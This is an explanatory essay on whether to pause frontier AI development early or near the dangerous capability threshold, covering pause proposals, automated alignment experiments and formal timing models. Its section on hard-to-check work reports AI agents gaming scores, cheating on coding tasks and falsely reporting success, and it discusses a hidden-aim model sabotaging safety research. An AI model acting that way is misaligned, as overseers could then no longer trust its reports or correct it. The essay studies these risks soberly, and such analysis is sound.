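# When to pause AI development: early, or close to dangerous capability

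## What is being proposed, and who wants it when?

An AI pause is a temporary stop to making the most capable AI models more capable, while existing models stay in use. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed pauses ranging from six months of restraint by a handful of companies to an international treaty with no end date. They usually argue that AI may soon be able to cause a catastrophe or escape human control, and that nobody yet knows a reliable way to prevent this. Some people who accept this argument want to stop as soon as possible, while others want to stop only when AI is close to being dangerous.

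### How developers make frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Training begins with pretraining, in which software adjusts billions of numbers inside a neural network until the network predicts text well. Later, reinforcement learning adjusts those numbers further by rewarding the model for completing tasks. A large pretraining run can occupy a data centre full of specialised chips for months. Many proposals define their limits in terms of computing power ("compute") because it is the input that outsiders can most easily count.

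AI progress depends on better methods as well as chips. Between large training runs, researchers test ideas on smaller models, and the methods they find let the next model get more out of the same hardware. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by a small research group called the AI Futures Project, divides this work into coding, which turns ideas into experiments, and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

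AI already does some of this research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a spectrum of AI involvement. At one end, companies have for years used models to speed up the mathematics on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, with no human involved. Amodei writes that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to in the near future.

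Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much dangerous capabilities would be delayed if one pretraining run were put off by six weeks while research continued. The AI Futures Project's model gave a delay of two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. If the estimate is roughly right, a short pause that stops only the big training runs, and not research, would delay dangerous capabilities very little.

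### From the open letter to the forum debate

The idea reached a wide public on 22 March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, who now number more than 31,000, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. Work on making existing systems safer and more accurate would continue.

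Timing was already in dispute. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of the computing power used to train them. The signatories quoted this and agreed, adding "That point is now," but no leading company paused.

That September the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, held a debate on pausing AI. Everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, but they could not agree on what a pause was, whether one could work, or whether it would make things better. *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the debate (Alexander, 2023), describes at least some common ground about what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban models above some level of training compute, but leave smaller models and new uses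 of existing ones alone or hand them to a regulator. To enforce the ban, they would track high-end chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that did not join the pause.

Beyond that, Alexander sorted the opinions into five groups.

The *simple pause*, which the letter had asked for, would have everybody stop now for a fixed time. Alexander reports that the organisers could not find anyone to argue for it. Most people thought that companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so they might lose nothing by agreeing. Chips would keep improving during the pause, leaving an overhang, which is unused computing power (or known but unused methods) that makes progress faster once a pause ends. Anyone who ignored the pause would also have caught up by the end.

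A *surgical pause* is also short, but its supporters would time it to begin just before AI becomes dangerous, because they think safety researchers get more done when they have more advanced models to experiment on. It would last slightly less time than a rival would need to catch up. In Alexander's example, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the right length is 1.9999 years. Alexander concedes that the West might not know how close it is to the verge or how long its lead is.

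A *regulatory pause* lasts until governments have finished a particular task, such as setting up a regulator. David Manheim, one of the debaters, proposed an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, and development could resume once it was running. The agency would fast-track small systems and monitor new frontier models for signs of danger. Regulators might test a model by asking it to hack computers or spread copies of itself.

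The other two groups wanted a *total stop*, which Alexander could imagine lasting a few decades at most, and *no pause* at all.

Holly Elmore, who was leading protests against AI companies, objected to these categories. She told Alexander that the line between a "mere" pause and a regulatory one came too much from opponents. She wrote that campaigners mostly wanted a long pause, in which regulation could take shape and alignment research (the attempt to make AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend) could succeed. Later demands somewhat support her account. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new statement, which has more than 134,000 signatures, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The prohibition has no set number of months and would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably,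 and strong public support for doing so.

### What stops and what keeps running

That later demand is for a *halt*, a stop with no set end, which governments lift only when they judge it safe to build stronger AI. A *pause* is a temporary stop. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. People use the three words loosely, and those arguing about "the pause" often have different policies in mind.

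The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, has drafted a treaty to stop dangerous advances in AI capability while people keep access to today's AI applications. The treaty, proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), works mainly by limiting the scale of training and restricting certain AI research, according to MIRI's summary. It therefore covers both ways of producing a stronger model, larger training runs and better methods.

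Few proposals are this specific. *AI pause: the case for ASAP*, by the researcher Katja Grace, argues briefly for pausing quickly. Readers asked whether "pause now" would forbid training runs above some number of operations, new data centres, or higher scores on a programming test. Another reader defended the vagueness, taking Grace to be asking people who favour a later pause whether they have a good reason not to start their preferred kind of pause now.

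Restricting the release of finished models is not a pause by the definition above, because companies can keep developing stronger models internally. At the time of Grace's post, the US government had put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models and had asked OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6, which some readers called a pause. One reader called stopping release without stopping development "in many ways worse than useless". Another considered it about neutral because it slightly weakens the incentive to build new models but greatly reduces outside scrutiny of the companies' internal models.

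It is also unclear how much a pause would change for everybody else. One reader, commenting on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay against pausing, expected economic growth to climb comfortably above 5% a year even if AI stopped getting smarter in 2027, because firms would still be fitting existing AI into robots and other machines. The essay's author was very sceptical. Many pause proposals would limit the supply of AI chips, which are also needed to train robots.

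### One company, one country, or everyone

A single company can pause without any law or treaty. It stops improving its models and uses its lead over competitors to do safety work. Alexander noted in 2023 that OpenAI and an earlier incarnation of DeepMind had promised to do this when the time was right, "with varying levels of believability". The company can wait without falling behind only until its nearest competitor catches up.

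A national pause would cover all the AI companies in one country, in practice the United States. *Stop AI Now*, by a former student of the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the companies ending their research operations and sending their staff on holiday. This would be faster to arrange than a treaty, though it would still have to get through domestic politics. It would also be temporary. How long it lasted would depend on how hard China is racing, how far behind it is, and how much of its progress comes from copying American companies. *Stop AI Now* expects a few months, or a few years with luck.

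An international pause removes that deadline, at least among the countries that take part and comply. It also takes the longest to set up, because the US and China would have to agree and then bring in everyone else. The best-known recent version is *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project. Semafor described it as a temporary pause of frontier research by the two countries. An interview (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*) with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, describes it as roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development, which is closer to pacing.

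These options can follow one another. Lifland wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed set on racing, the US would resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race.

The argument about timing also depends on which of these options is chosen, as a commenter under Grace's post noted. The claim that "we can only pause for a few months" makes sense for a country whose rivals are a few months behind. The commenter knew of nobody who thought an international pause was feasible but could be sustained only for months. Someone who wants to save the pause for later therefore needs to say which kind they mean.

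### Early and late

An *early pause* begins before people judge frontier models to be close to dangerous capability, and a *late pause* begins once they do. The *dangerous capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a model could cause or enable a catastrophe, including loss of human control.

Whether a pause is early or late depends on how far AI is from dangerous capability when the pause begins. A pause that began in January 2027 would be early if AI were ten years from that threshold, and late if AI were going to cross it the following summer. Two people can therefore support a pause on the same date even if one thinks it is early and the other fears it is nearly too late.

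It helps to have some landmarks. The AI Futures Project defines several, and in order they run roughly as follows:

1. **Automated Coder.** An AI that can do all of a leading AI project's coding and replace its entire coding staff. Humans still choose the research directions.
2. **Takeoff.** A period of fast progress rather than a single event, in which AI does most of the research that improves AI. During it comes the superhuman AI researcher, whose research taste matches that of the best human and which makes human AI researchers obsolete.
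3. **Top-expert-dominating AI.** An AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
4. **Superintelligence.** An AI that is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The time between these points could be short. In some of the group's simulations, the step from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes months. In others, progress stops accelerating until more computing power arrives. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the chance of getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence at 30% within a year and 60% within three years. In the interview on Plan A, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. These are judgments informed by a model, and the group says many of the model's inputs are intuitive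 guesses.

None of the landmarks is the dangerous capability threshold. Some people place that threshold at superintelligence, some at the start of takeoff, and others suspect it is not far above current models. Stopping "at human level" would be a late pause if the threshold is superintelligence, but might come after the disaster if the threshold is not far above current models.

### Who wants what

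**Pause now.** Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, holds that stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding stopping too much. MIRI wants to go beyond a pause to a global halt, and in *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) it still presented its draft treaty as evidence that a halt is possible. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training during a *New York Times* DealBook panel in November 2026.

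**Some people want to pause later, when AI is more capable.** Grace says she often hears the view that AI development should pause at some point, but not yet. Alexander leaned this way in 2023, reasoning that a six-month pause should probably come right before AI becomes dangerous. He was not fully committed to this and was equally willing to consider a regulatory pause.

**Prepare now and pause at a trigger.** People in this camp want governments and companies to build the means of stopping first, and to use them when an event agreed in advance occurs, such as a model passing a test of dangerous ability. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued for preparing in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. He wrote that the tools must exist "before we need them", but did not name a trigger. An anonymous researcher at a major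 lab had argued for conditional pauses in the 2023 forum debate.

**Never pause.** In that debate Nora Belrose, then at the open-source research group EleutherAI, predicted that a pause would move research to countries and illegal labs that cared less about safety. Others object to losing the technology. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* likens a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880, and wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that investment would collapse and never recover. Max Hodak, a neurotechnology entrepreneur on the panel with Hendrycks, said that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". The US government is not planning a pause either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the terms at a White House meeting with technology executives in September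 2026 were for the executives to press ahead and police themselves.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants the industry to slow down and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. As a first step in pacing development, Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wants a full stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the company to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85.

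### The two claims in dispute

People who would wait to pause until AI is close to dangerous capability think that the means of pausing are scarce. There is only so much political will, and a leading company or country has only so much of a lead. Grace, who doubts this, calls the supposed stock "pausing credit". On this view, a few months of credit used today won't be available later, when they would matter more. A pause that came too soon and seemed pointless might also turn the public against the next one.

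People who want to pause AI development now think that waiting for the last safe moment means pausing too late, because nobody will recognise that moment in time. They argue that developers can't tell where the threshold for dangerous capability is, and that progress may jump. Pausing also takes time, so they think the decision has to come some way before the threshold.

Both claims could be true. If political will were plentiful, a government could pause now and pause again later, and the case for holding off would be much weaker. If the threshold were easy to see coming and stopping were quick, waiting for it would carry little risk. The choice is difficult if a government can pause only once and has no dependable way to tell when it should.

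## Why might a month of pause be worth more later?

People who would save the pause for later usually argue from research, as supporters of the surgical pause do. Step by step, the reasoning is:

1. Safety researchers learn more from models that resemble the dangerous ones.
2. More capable models can do more of the safety research themselves.
3. Safety research therefore goes faster as AI approaches the dangerous capability threshold.
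4. A pause holds AI at one level, so it gives researchers extra time with models of that level.
5. A month of late pause therefore yields more safety research than a month of early pause, provided it starts before AI crosses the threshold.

The fourth step matters because an early pause only postpones the months that researchers will later have with better models, and adds a month with today's models. A late pause adds a month with the better models instead. If safety research advances at a rate r(c) when AI has capability c, a pause of length T adds about r(c) × T of research progress. A late pause therefore adds more progress than an early one if r rises with c, the same amount if r is flat, and less if r falls.

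In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander applied this reasoning to 2023 and concluded that "we probably shouldn't pause for six months, starting right now". The anonymous lab researcher who argued for conditional pauses in the same debate called access to more powerful models a huge boost for many kinds of alignment research. The researcher added that waiting would also give people practice deploying stronger models and let them see how others misuse them instead of guessing.

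### Experimenting on stronger models

Nora Belrose, who opposed any pause, argued that before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to examine. They wrote theory, debated philosophy and ran toy experiments. Belrose thinks most of this work led nowhere and some of it still misleads people. Belrose expected the field to return to that state during a pause, and plausible but false ideas to become orthodoxy because nobody could run the experiments that would refute them.

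Others in the debate thought this was too harsh on the early theorists. Daniel Filan pointed out that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the best-known work of the period, got some things right and even described roughly the direction alignment research later took. Another commenter noted that if alignment is very hard, we should expect the early theory to fail, and its failure doesn't suggest that today's experiments will succeed.

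Another, simpler problem with using this history against a pause today is that researchers before 2020 had no capable models, while researchers who paused in late 2026 would keep models far stronger than anything Belrose had in mind in 2023. Researchers still have much to learn from these models. The history shows that having some capable models is much better than having none, but not how much more researchers would learn from the next generation.

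*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* describes the "capability-independent safety hypothesis", which directly opposes Belrose's view. Its proponents think researchers can do much or most of the important work with theory, or with old models such as GPT-2. They think stronger models mainly bring new dangers, such as deception and situational awareness, which is a model's grasp of its own circumstances, including whether somebody is testing it.

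These examples support the other side at least as well. GPT-2 cannot plan a deception, so researchers cannot use it to learn how to stop a model that can. To study failures of this kind, they need a model capable enough to have them. But somebody then has to build that model and contain it, and the more closely it resembles the dangerous ones, the more dangerous it is to study.

Working with realistic models also slows research down. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, one safety researcher's reflections on their own project, reports that when the experiments moved from toy models to real ones, runs went from less than an hour to more than three, and the results became harder to interpret. Researchers may learn more from each experiment on a stronger model, but they complete fewer in a month.

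### Putting AI to work on safety

In 2023 the idea that AI would do safety research was mostly a hope. By 2026 there were experiments.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment from April. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a problem in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI smarter than themselves. Scores ran from 0, if the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, to 1, if it reached its full ability. Two human researchers got to 0.23 in seven days. After five more days, the Claude agents got to 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had worked on. But when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

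In a second, broader experiment, published in August as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten familiar ways in which models misbehave, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each one, a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

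Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave them up to eight hours. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, and cost about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a human. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from a human's idea than when they chose their own.

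Anthropic also tried something closer to what a company would do during a late pause. It assigned Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods in 60 hours and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through the company's full process, reached 72%.

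So capable models can do some safety research quickly, but it is less clear how much they speed up the whole field. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, in which the median respondent thought Claude Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold. Anthropic thinks the real figure is a bit lower, and the survey was not limited to safety staff. The researcher who moved from toy models to real ones expected a gain of only 1.5 to 2 times from better tools.

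These results support the second step of the argument, but they also weaken the case for waiting longer, because part of the gain that people were waiting for in 2023 has arrived. The Claude agents would keep working during a pause that began now, so the case for waiting depends on how much better the next models will be at safety research.

People who want to pause now also object that an AI good enough to speed up safety research can speed up capability research too. It will probably help capability research more, because progress there is easier to measure. A developer can train a model, run a benchmark and see at once whether it improved. Safety researchers can only infer from indirect tests whether a model would misbehave once it had real power. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the same contrast.

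How much it matters that AI would also speed up capability research depends on what the pause covers. If all capability research stops, AI's skill at it makes no difference during the pause. If only the large training runs stop, AI agents can keep finding better methods. The objection is strongest for the time just before a late pause. If AI has made capability research ten times faster, starting the pause one month late allows what would once have been ten months of progress. The months close to the threshold, which might be the most productive for safety, would therefore also be the easiest to miss.

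### The tenfold claim

The best-known figure for the gain from waiting comes from a short exchange between two users of the Effective Altruism Forum. Tremlett invited readers to discuss a series of essays on how to make the future better if humanity survives (*Better Futures Highlight Week*, 2026). In the thread that followed, *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why the philosopher Will MacAskill, who co-wrote some of the essays, wanted a pause only after AI reached human level.

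Dai suggested that people could use an early pause to work on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how to tell when it goes right. They could also press AI companies to build models that are unsure about morality and want to do what is actually good, and look for ways to make such models safe.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which published the essays, replied that a pause would be much more useful for each of these problems once AI could help solve them, "plausibly by 10x". He would choose an international pause in two years over one now. He also thought that pausing shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful.

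Davidson gave this estimate informally, without a calculation, and called his views very tentative. He was talking about Dai's examples, which are largely philosophical, and not about technical alignment research, so people who quote the number in arguments about alignment are applying it beyond its original subject. He still supported efforts to bring a pause closer, partly because the world might need one within two years.

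Still, if he is right, one month of late pause would be worth ten months of early pause. Counting only the research, even a late pause with a one-in-five chance of happening would be worth twice as much, on average, as an early pause of the same length that was sure to happen. But if the late pause never came, the world would lose that research and also cross the threshold without having stopped at all. Formal models such as Bostrom's are meant to account for that risk as well.

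His remark about GPT-4 is persuasive evidence that AI has improved as a research assistant since 2023, because GPT-4 could not have run the experiments that Claude ran in 2026. But the tenfold claim is about how much AI will improve between now and a later pause.

One of Dai's two main replies about research was that AI may be especially bad at the fields that matter most here. Developers train models with huge amounts of data or with fast, easy feedback, and philosophy and long-term strategy offer little of either. By the time of a late pause, AI might have sped up mathematics, coding and the manipulation of people far more than careful thought about what to do. Dai feared it could even slow that thinking down by producing bad but persuasive arguments. For this kind of work, r would fall as models got stronger.

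The other reply was that an early pause could make late research more valuable. If people used the early pause to make AI better at philosophy and strategy, they would have better help in a later one.

Davidson doubted that anyone could do this with today's models. He also expected AI to speed up philosophy more than experimental science, since philosophers don't have to wait for laboratory results. He granted, though, that an AI that can't do philosophy properly won't speed it up at all. Dai has conceded in another discussion that the lack of experiments might favour philosophy. Neither had evidence that could settle the matter, which depends on whether people can tell good AI philosophy from bad.

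### Work that is hard to check

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, think that much of alignment research involves tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Examples include deciding what a model's behaviour in an experiment implies about its behaviour in the world, and combining many results into a single estimate of how risky a model is. Many reassuring experiments provide much less reassurance if they all share one mistaken assumption.

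They give several reasons to expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find than a human's:

- Developers train models to produce work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones that judges miss.
- Models also make mistakes that no human would make and that reviewers don't think to look for.
- Copies of one model tend to be wrong in the same way, so their agreement means little.

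In physics, later experiments usually expose an error, but in alignment, people might discover one only after releasing a dangerous AI they believed to be safe.

The two Anthropic experiments were designed to avoid this difficulty. Anthropic picked the April problem because it had a single objective score. The August study's academic version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that the results "may not generalize to open-ended, hard-to-supervise research". Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI is quickly taking over the running of experiments, and that the bottleneck is now turning vague worries into precise questions and choosing which of them matter. He did not expect AI to replace human judgement in those tasks within 18 months of March 2026. The August finding that human guidance didn't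 help is compatible with this, because people had already defined and chosen the questions when they built the benchmarks.

AI could still help with the questions that only people can judge, by freeing up researchers' time. If agents took over the measurable half of safety research, human researchers could at most double the time they spend on the harder half, which is far less than a tenfold increase.

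Safety researchers also have to trust the model that is helping them. In the usual plan for automated alignment, people check that one model is not secretly working against them, use it to help check a slightly stronger one, and repeat the process with increasingly strong models. If the first model is hiding its aims, it can sabotage the research meant to catch misaligned successors. Researchers therefore need at least a partial solution to alignment before they can safely use AI to find the full one.

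Current models already cut corners, though these experiments show no sign of a hidden plan. In April, some of the agents gamed the scoring. The most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so one agent skipped the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. In August, Anthropic found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. Bowkis and colleagues cite much higher rates on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating in its own study, partly because Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to show up in its written reasoning. It warns that future models' attempts might not.

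Models just below the danger threshold would be the most useful assistants, but their work would also be the hardest for people to check, which is a problem for anyone who wants to pause there. For research, the best time to pause is when AI can give the most help that researchers can still verify. That point may come well before the threshold, and it could be close to where AI is now.

### If alignment takes decades

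Even a very productive late pause might be too short. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out that even when AIs do most or all of the alignment research, the amount of time they have still matters. If everyone is racing, a company that slows down alone might not have much time.

How much a few months of pause would achieve depends on the size of the problem and how much AI speeds up the work. Suppose alignment needs another 20 years of work at today's pace. A six-month pause would not be enough even with a tenfold speed-up, which would provide five years of that work. A twofold speed-up would provide one year, and if the work depends on insights that AI can't speed up, the pause would provide only six months.

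In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai thinks that without a pause of perhaps several decades, at least one serious problem besides AI takeover will probably remain unsolved. For example, people may need to understand consciousness before they can know whether AIs can suffer. They may also need to solve metaphilosophy to defend themselves against AI persuasion, and Dai notes that comparable fields have gone decades without settling their main questions.

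For someone with this view, it doesn't matter which six months are chosen. They want a long halt like the one MIRI proposes, and no company or country has a big enough lead to stop for that long alone. Even a worldwide halt might not last long enough. When Alexander experimented with a forecasting tool in 2023, it estimated that transformative AI would arrive in about 2040, and the latest date he could get by severely restricting everyone's computing power was 2070.

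Pessimists still have to decide how capable AI should become before development halts. If governments halted it now, researchers would have only today's models to work with until the halt ended. Some researchers would rather let AI reach roughly the level of top human experts, hold it there under tight control for about ten years, and use it for safety work. This plan depends on people being able to keep the AI under control and check its work. Anyone who doubts either condition has good reason to stop earlier and rely on human researchers, even if they are slow.

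A short pause may still be valuable. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, and Carlsmith thinks that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference. A six-month pause could prevent a disaster if safety research would otherwise have finished up to six months too late. If AI provided useful help with that research during the pause, the pause could make up for a longer delay. But someone confident that the work will take decades gains little by timing those six months perfectly, and has more reason to ask which starting date would give a halt the best chance of lasting.

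## What do formal models say about the best moment?

Safety research may go faster later, but the timing of a pause affects more than research. During any delay, people keep dying of diseases that advanced AI might cure, and a dangerous AI model stays dangerous even if its developer stops improving it. Two papers from 2026 model the tradeoff between harms like these and the benefits of research. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds that fast development followed by a short pause at the very end is often best. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, usually finds that the best time to pause is the start of the takeoff.

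### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom takes a "person-affecting" standpoint, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. From this standpoint, never building superintelligence is also deadly, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine changes radically. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient whose disease is otherwise fatal.

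His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

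Waiting can be better than either if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. Suppose people die at a yearly rate d₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and d₁ = 1/1,400 after it, and research reduces the risk at a rate r. Life expectancy is then highest if people launch once the risk has fallen to

(d₀ − d₁) / (d₀ + r)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should come when the risk is about 19%, which takes 9.4 years to reach from a starting risk of 50%. If research removes half of the remaining risk each year, the launch should wait until the risk is about 3%, but reaching that level from 50% takes only 3.9 years. If research removes only 1% a year, people facing a 50% risk should launch at once, because ordinary deaths during the wait would outweigh the benefit of the research.

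These answers can be sensitive to the models' assumptions. In the last case, applying a 3% annual discount to future years of life changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best again.

### A burst of progress at the end

So far safety progress runs at the same speed throughout, so it makes no difference to research whether a delay comes early or late. Bostrom's multiphase model changes that. Phase 1 lasts until AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he deliberately doesn't define) is ready to deploy. Phase 2 is a chosen delay before anyone deploys it widely. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of Phase 2, when researchers can finally test the real system and get it to help them, and diminishing returns after they have solved the easier problems. He assumes these rates:

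| Period | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| Phase 2a | 0.3 years | 70% |
| Phase 2b | 1 year | 25% |
| Phase 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| Phase 2d | no end | 2% |

The first 1.3 years of Phase 2 cut the risk almost in half. At the Phase 1 rate, the same reduction would take more than 12 years.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models a case in which AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50%. Research during those five years (Phase 1) cuts the remaining risk by 5% a year, to 39%. The best pause then lasts 1.3 years and lowers the risk to 20%, at which point launching becomes better than waiting longer. The best pause is about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, and five years if it starts at 95%.

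Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1. In the 50% case, the best plan is then to get AGI immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have been ready. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch is higher, about 26%, because researchers lose five years of earlier work, but people get the benefits five years sooner.

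These pause lengths follow closely from the assumptions. Many are exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, which is when the two fast periods end. The model is useful for working out how long to pause if there is a windfall of this size, but it isn't evidence that there will be one.

The best length for a pause also depends on test results, if tests can reveal how dangerous the system is. In a version of the model with imperfect safety tests, people launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. When AGI is five years away and Phase 1 research is slow, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. Testing lowers the risk only if whoever is in charge is willing to act on a failed test.

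### Objections to Bostrom's assumptions

Several readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to its choice of whose interests to count, and which ones. One pointed out that people want things besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, such as happy children or a world that doesn't end. Another argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he considers the person-affecting standpoint only one part of ethics, but one worth analysing separately. Another reader defended him, arguing that most people do care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends.

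Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. From this standpoint, a one-in-five chance of extinction counts the same as the certain death of one person in five, although only extinction rules out all later generations.

Olle Häggström, who wants a full stop, responded more harshly. In *full speed ahead*, he treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His objection isn't only about future generations, because he was 58 when he wrote this and worried that AI might kill him before he turned 65.

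Counting future generations would affect how long people should wait more than when they should pause. If the harm from delay is small compared with humanity's whole future, people should wait much longer, but the first months of Phase 2 would still reduce risk more than the same number of months in Phase 1. After the periods of fast safety progress in Phase 2, however, there is also a case for an early pause. Bostrom assumes that research removes 5% or 10% of the risk a year in Phase 1 and only 2% a year in the last stretch of Phase 2, so anyone willing to wait for decades should spend some of that time before AGI exists. Bostrom doesn't compare an early pause with a late one, because he allows people to shorten Phase 1 but not to lengthen it.

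His model also assumes that AI is safe in the laboratory. It can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so a finished AGI can sit in a data centre for 1.3 years without escaping or sabotaging the safety research. He considers that near-AGI systems might make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading bioweapons, and represents this by doubling the ordinary death rate during Phase 2. This shortens the best pause in some cases. But it adds only about 2.5% a year to each person's chance of dying, which is very little if the AI in the laboratory is a serious threat.

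### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom's formulas assume that the pause works. He also lists 14 ways a real pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, and warns that a bungled pause could do more harm than good.

Only one of the 14 is specific to starting too early, which is that people may decide the pause was pointless and become less willing to pause again. Most of the others apply to a late pause too. Development could move elsewhere, as Nora Belrose predicted, and an exemption for national security could shift it into the military, where outsiders would see less of it. Countries that sign a treaty could cheat, or accuse each other of cheating. Badly written rules could create paperwork that slows useful applications and does nothing about the real risks. A temporary pause could become a permanent ban.

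Bostrom thinks the leading developer would avoid many of these problems if it paused alone and used up its lead. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, shorter than most of the pauses in his examples.

### Gan's two kinds of danger

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, drops the assumption that AI is harmless until launch. Gan's model covers the takeoff, which runs from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI and lasts 18 months at full speed. A catastrophe, defined as humans irreversibly losing control of AI, can happen at any point during the takeoff.

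The model uses hazards, which add up over time. If the total hazard over the whole takeoff is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability corresponds to an H of about 1.386.

Hazard comes from two sources. *State hazard* is the danger of having a model of a given capability. It accumulates over time, because each month gives the model more chances to act against its developers. *Step hazard* is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties are still unknown. It depends on how far capability rises, however long that takes. Gan compares the two to climbing a mountain, where each day spent high up is risky and so is each stretch of the climb.

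Slowing down and pausing affect the two hazards differently. A developer that makes the same progress more slowly faces the same step hazard but more state hazard, so slowing down increases the total risk unless safety researchers use the extra time well. During a pause there is no step hazard, but the state hazard of the existing model continues.

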